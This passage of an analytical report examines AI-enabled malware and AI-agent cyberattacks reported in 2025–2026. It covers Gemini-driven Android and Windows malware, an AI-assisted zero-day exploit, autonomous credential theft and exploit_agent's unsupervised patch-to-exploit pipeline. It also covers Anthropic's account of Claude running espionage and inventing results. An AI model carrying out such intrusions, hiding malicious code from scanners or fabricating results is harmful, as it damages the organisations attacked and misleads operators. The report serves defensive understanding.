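*AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports an April 2026 interview with Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and now works for the security company Expel. Hutchins argues that malware has rewritten its own code for decades, and that the industry solved this problem by moving from signatures to behavioural detection, which watches what a program does. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files however its code is written. He adds that criminals can already buy tools that rewrite malware reliably without AI, so they have little reason to choose a worse method.

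Hutchins's argument applies directly to PROMPTFLUX, though he did not mention GTIG's report by name. It also applies to PROMPTSTEAL, since copying large numbers of documents and sending them to an unfamiliar server is suspicious whoever wrote the commands. The argument is weaker against QUIETVAULT, which works partly through a tool the victim trusts. It also assumes the victim has modern protection. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* concluded that defenders needed to replace static detection tools, which suggests that some still rely on them.

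In the same interview, Hutchins dismissed fully autonomous malware because, he said, language models cannot truly reason. That part of his case has become less convincing, since by November 2026 Google was describing attackers who deployed frameworks of several AI agents working autonomously.

Attackers can also use AI to disguise malware before an attack, which is simpler. In May 2026 Google described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that suspected Russian actors had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code, apparently written by an LLM, to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. This malware doesn't need a model while it runs, so cancelling an API key can't disable it.

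Martin Kraemer of the security training company KnowBe4 told Assured Intelligence that PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT would have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now. He said more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK, and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Many scanners therefore missed them, but a file scan does not show whether security software would stop the program once it ran.

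*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers a larger set of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of them, or 3%, on customers' computers, and the company's products blocked all 12. Most of the rest were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI brand name.

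None of the 12 belonged to a family that GTIG had described, and Unit 42 does not describe any of them as calling a model while running. Seven were versions of one ransomware program, probably written with AI help. These findings support the view that the kind of malware GTIG described was rare. But the data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG, so the study cannot show whether the technique spread afterwards. Unit 42 and Expel also sell protection, so both gain from the message that good products already stop these threats.

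### HONESTCUE and a contradiction in Google's account

The next case, HONESTCUE, was neither more capable nor more widely used than the November families. Later malware should have been one or the other if those families were early indicators. GTIG first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025, and Google described it in February 2026 as probably a proof of concept by one developer or a small group. GTIG had not linked it to any known actor.

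HONESTCUE uses Gemini to generate the code for its second stage, which downloads and starts another piece of malware. It runs this code in memory without saving it to disk, so a scanner that examines stored files has less to find. Google pointed out that the request for the code would probably look harmless to anyone who did not know that it came from malware. The same difficulty arises when Gemini is used for North Korean job applications.

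In February 2026 Google contrasted HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX, saying that HONESTCUE did not use the model to update itself. But in May Google wrote that HONESTCUE prompted Gemini for ways to disguise its code so that it could modify itself, and named a different programming language than in February. The wording of the May description closely follows Google's November 2025 description of PROMPTFLUX.

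The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. The May report presents the passage as a reminder of earlier findings and mentions no new samples, and its table still lists HONESTCUE as generating a payload and PROMPTFLUX as modifying itself. The February account is more detailed and is the better source. Anyone relying on the May text would wrongly count a second family of malware that rewrites itself.

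### PROMPTSPY, from one trick to a general tool

PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access to a phone. ESET announced it on 19 February 2026, according to The Next Web's *When malware learns to think*. The malware sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on the screen, and Gemini replies with the taps and swipes needed to pin the malicious app in the list of recent apps, which makes it harder to close.

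The steps vary between phones, so a fixed list of taps would fail on many of them. ESET's Lukáš Štefanko told SecurityBrief New Zealand that generative AI lets attackers adapt to almost any device, layout or operating system version. This is a better reason to call a model than PROMPTSTEAL had. But AI played a small part in the malware ESET found. SecurityBrief Asia noted that the AI was separate from the main function, which let attackers watch and control the phone remotely. Android Authority added that the malware might be only a proof of concept.

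In May 2026 Google reported that PROMPTSPY's AI component could do more than ESET's finding had suggested. GTIG concluded that the developers had designed it for many kinds of task on the phone, because the malware supplies the goal separately from its standing instructions to Gemini. GTIG also found that PROMPTSPY could record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it to get back into the device. An invisible layer over the uninstall button stops the victim from removing the app, as ESET had also illustrated.

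Google called PROMPTSPY a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", a phrase that describes what the malware's design would allow. The only task Google and ESET specifically describe Gemini performing is pinning the app, and Google did not identify any victims.

The developers also guarded against the weakness that made PROMPTFLUX easy to disable. Operators can send PROMPTSPY a new Gemini key or control server address without reinstalling it. Cancelling one key would therefore interrupt the AI component only until the operators supplied another, and the remote-control functions do not need Gemini. Google disabled the assets it had linked to the actor and said it had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store. Android's built-in protection blocks the known versions on phones with Google's services.

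## Finding flaws and running attacks with AI

PROMPTSPY works only on a phone that attackers have already infected. To get into a system, attackers often need a flaw in its software. Defenders look for the same flaws, and in an early case Google credited its own AI agent, Big Sleep, with finding one.

### Two zero-days

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep and GTIG had stopped attackers from using a zero-day in SQLite, a small database program built into many phones, browsers and other applications. GTIG had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw but could not identify it. Google's researchers used Big Sleep to find the flaw, and SQLite's developers then fixed it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack of this kind.

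Google did not name the attackers or describe the signs GTIG had seen. Without those details, it is hard to judge how much Big Sleep contributed, because finding a flaw is much easier if somebody has already narrowed the search to one part of a program. Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed and that SQLite's developers fixed it, but not Google's claim that attackers knew about it.

In the second case, which Google reported in May 2026, well-known criminals had worked together on a plan to attack many organisations at once. GTIG analysed their exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and found one for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage systems through a browser. Google believes this exploit was developed with the help of AI, which GTIG had not seen before with a zero-day.

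The flaw let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, a second check after the password, such as a code sent to a phone. The tool's developer had written an exception that made the program trust the user without this check. The second check exists to make stolen passwords useless, so without it, criminals who already had stolen passwords could have used them.

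GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw, and Google says the discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* dropped the "may". It also credited Big Sleep with finding the flaw, but Google credits GTIG's analysis of the criminals' exploits.

### Did AI find the flaw or only write the script?

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit. It bases this on the script, which had detailed help menus, tidy textbook formatting and many explanatory notes like those in teaching material. The script also gave the flaw a severity score the model had made up. The security industry uses such scores to rank published flaws, so a criminal has little reason to put one in a private attack tool.

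These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. If a skilled hacker noticed the exception while reading the tool's code, described it to a chatbot and asked for a program that exploits it, the chatbot would probably produce the same notes and menus, and might well invent the same score.

Google's second argument is based on the type of flaw. Standard automated tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they would probably miss a rule that works as written but contradicts the purpose of the login check. Language models can compare what a developer seems to have intended with what the code allows. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but people also find logic errors by reading code. Google also says models still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

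The criminals' conversations with the model could settle the question, but Google probably has no record of them, because it does not believe the criminals used Gemini. Larsen (2026), a member of GTIG, says in the summary *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the exploit was developed "with the assistance of AI". This more modest wording fits the evidence better.

Government-backed groups were also using AI to look for flaws, and Google could read some of their requests. UNC2814, which Google links to China, told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked it about flaws in routers and other devices. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks APT45 could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. Other attackers tried giving a model more than 85,000 past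 cases from a Chinese programme that rewarded people for reporting flaws, so that it would examine code more like an experienced researcher. Google does not say that any of this work led to a new zero-day or a successful break-in.

### Credential theft in under six hours

The September 2026 report shifted its focus from finding flaws with AI to running attacks with it. In its most prominent case, a criminal, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems, the computing power and storage it rents over the internet. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions into a system of several agents. The agents had written playbooks for scanning other organisations for weaknesses and collecting their credentials.

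The agents fixed errors as they arose and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from, without waiting for an operator. The traffic came from the first victim's systems, so it looked legitimate. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials.

SiliconANGLE and ITPro both describe the attacker breaking into the cloud systems first and setting up AI agents afterwards, although ITPro's article opens by saying that attackers used agents to break in too. The difference matters because the break-in may have been the hardest part, and nothing in these accounts shows that AI did it.

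The techniques were old, and CyberInsider reports that GTIG considered the agents' speed and independence the important change. Six hours is hard to interpret without knowing how long a skilled criminal with ordinary scripts would have taken. Attackers automated scanning and password theft long before language models existed. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could handle unexpected errors, which would stop a script until someone fixed it.

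GTIG also found an exposed server with a control panel that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services. A Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design an agent that would carry out the early stages of a break-in by itself. The group never got past trying to build the agent, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

In September GTIG had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, but press accounts differed on exactly what it had not seen. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reported that GTIG had seen no attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. CyberInsider made the narrower claim that GTIG had seen no system that both found zero-days and used them against real targets without human help. Google's next report changed the first finding but did not clearly change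 the second.

### The attack reported as fully automated

In November 2026 GTIG described a system it had found on another exposed server and named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that when the maker of a widely used program released a fix, the system's agents found the flaw by comparing the code before and after the change. They then wrote an exploit and ran it against computers that might not have the fix yet.

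This is easier than finding a zero-day, because the fix shows where to look. It also means exploit_agent attacked flaws that the software's makers already knew about. A system that finds unknown flaws and uses them to attack real targets would be a further step. CyberInsider said GTIG had not seen one in September.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script deleted web shells left by rival attackers.

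Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG told Information Age that this was the first case GTIG had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole process from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in.

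The stolen data gives Vanderlee some support because it shows that break-ins occurred. But the password-guessing scripts could have produced some or all of them, and the published descriptions do not connect any particular victim to a particular exploit. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached with the system. Google also acknowledged that some AI-written exploits failed and that such tools often left recognisable traces.

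The description of the hackers as Russian-speaking is based on comments in the code. One comment, in a settings file, was an instruction to enter API keys there and not in a chat. Comments can show what language a developer or user reads, but they do not identify a country or group, and GTIG named neither. An AI assistant may have written the comments in the language its user was typing in. The victims' data suggested that the hackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

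Exploit_agent could use both commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines, so a company that closed their account would have slowed the system without necessarily stopping it. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, was suspected of running openly available models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could read its prompts. In other cases of stolen computing power and AI access, some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, according to Matthews.

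### What "fully automated" means

Google uses a numbered scale to describe how far attackers' use of AI has progressed. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill, reports that GTIG's analysts put the threat at Stage 5 in November. At this stage, AI models carry out several parts of the attack lifecycle, and at least one human operator is involved. Yet Google said in the statement announcing the report that attackers were scanning updates and building attacks "all without human involvement".

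The two descriptions can both be true if they refer to different parts of the operation. Somebody had to set up the server, supply the API keys and start exploit_agent. After that, the system could go from a new fix to an attack without anyone's approval. "Fully automated" accurately describes that sequence, if it worked as designed, but not the whole operation. Otto's statement that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion" goes further than the words he quotes from Google, which cover finding and exploiting the flaw. It is unclear whether agents or people ran the scripts for exploring networks afterwards.

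Most of the other activity in the report was less autonomous. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes a passage about several attackers who used open-source security-testing tools to automate "discrete phases" and specific tasks during break-ins. Their targets included a US aerospace organisation.

Stage 5 is also a poor marker of what was new in November. The September report had already said, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that attackers were using AI in "multiple stages of an attack lifecycle". The credential theft seems to meet the definition too, since an operator set up agents that then did the scanning and stealing. The definition does not mention the step that exploit_agent added, which was going from a flaw to an exploit with nobody checking it.

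### Anthropic's earlier case and Britain's forecast

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese government had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had breached a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points, for example to approve the move from research to exploitation. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

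This campaign would also fit Stage 5, because a model did most of the attack and people supervised it. Google's finding can therefore be called a first only if the approval step matters, since the attackers Anthropic reported kept that step and exploit_agent did not have it. Anthropic's case was more ambitious in other respects, because it involved espionage against chosen targets, while exploit_agent looked for anyone who had not installed a fix. Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with Claude and estimate how much of the work the model did. GTIG had a server and its contents, which are good evidence of the system's purpose but weaker evidence of how often it succeeded.

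Anthropic later gave the espionage campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as a medium-risk group. It attributed the danger to the way an agent linked the techniques together, and GTIG said much the same about what made the credential theft different.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had been more cautious. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The November finding does not clearly disprove this, because Exploit_agent attacked known flaws and left obvious traces, which few specialists would call advanced, and people still took part in the operation. In the same assessment, the NCSC predicted that AI would further shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers use it, which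 is what Exploit_agent's designers were trying to do.

In November 2025, Google predicted in its *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* that attackers' use of AI would change from the exception to the norm. In September 2026, Hultquist said it was safe to assume that every threat actor was using AI in some way. This fits the prediction, but Hultquist works for Google and was stating an assumption rather than a measurement. A fair test would count how many of a large set of break-ins involved AI, though investigators would still miss attackers who used a chatbot and left no trace of it.

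### Whether attackers are getting faster

Information Age describes an August 2026 campaign against users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, and the campaign reached hundreds of organisations. In Google's statement on the November report, Hultquist said that most attackers were still going after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

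Google's monthly figures also suggest a rise in attacks on unknown flaws. Otto reports that GTIG counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The figures do not show how attackers found the flaws. The count should rise if AI is helping attackers find them, but it would also rise if defenders became better at noticing attacks, and the highest figure covers a single month.

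After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. More exploits therefore do not always mean more danger, but defenders still have to spend time finding the few that work.

Costello thinks well-resourced government groups keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations. He expects AI to matter more for smaller criminals, including ransomware crews, who can use it for work that once required a specialist.

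### Who gains more from AI?

Google has argued since it launched its AI Cyber Defense Initiative in February 2024 that AI can favour defenders. Security specialists often describe a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs to find only one way in while a defender has to block them all. Google says AI could reverse this by examining far more code and warning signs than human staff can. The SQLite case is a good example of AI helping defenders in this way.

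By November 2026 Hultquist sounded less confident. He said defenders would have to adopt "agentic defense" or "risk falling behind", which is a reason to use defensive AI but not a claim that defenders are ahead. Google similarly concedes, in an article about its red team, the employees who attack Google's own systems to test them, that AI gives defenders powerful new abilities and attackers a formidable set of tools.

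The main objection to Google's original argument is about what happens after someone finds a flaw. Costello points out that a fix becomes public on release but protects only the people who have installed it. A company that installs fixes ten days after release is safe if attackers need three weeks to work out what the fix changed and write an exploit, but it is exposed for nine days if an AI system can do this in a day.

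Better defensive AI could make this worse for organisations that are slow to install updates. If agents such as Big Sleep find more flaws, software makers will release more fixes, and a system like exploit_agent can use each fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Google's CodeMender agent writes fixes automatically for software makers but does not install them on customers' computers. Automatic updates would close much of the gap between a fix's release and its installation, but many organisations delay them because a faulty update can stop important systems from working.

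Defenders can also limit what an attacker gains from a flaw. CyberInsider recommends restricting what cloud credentials can do and replacing exposed ones. These steps would have made the thousands of credentials stolen in six hours less useful. Security teams may notice automated tools by the traces they leave, although Google expects later versions to be harder to detect.

AI therefore seems to help defenders most before a flaw becomes public, when a software maker can find and fix it without telling attackers where to look. Once the fix is out, whoever moves faster has the advantage. Even after SQLite's developers fixed their flaw before attackers could use it, the makers of every affected application still had to add the new version to their products and get it to their users.
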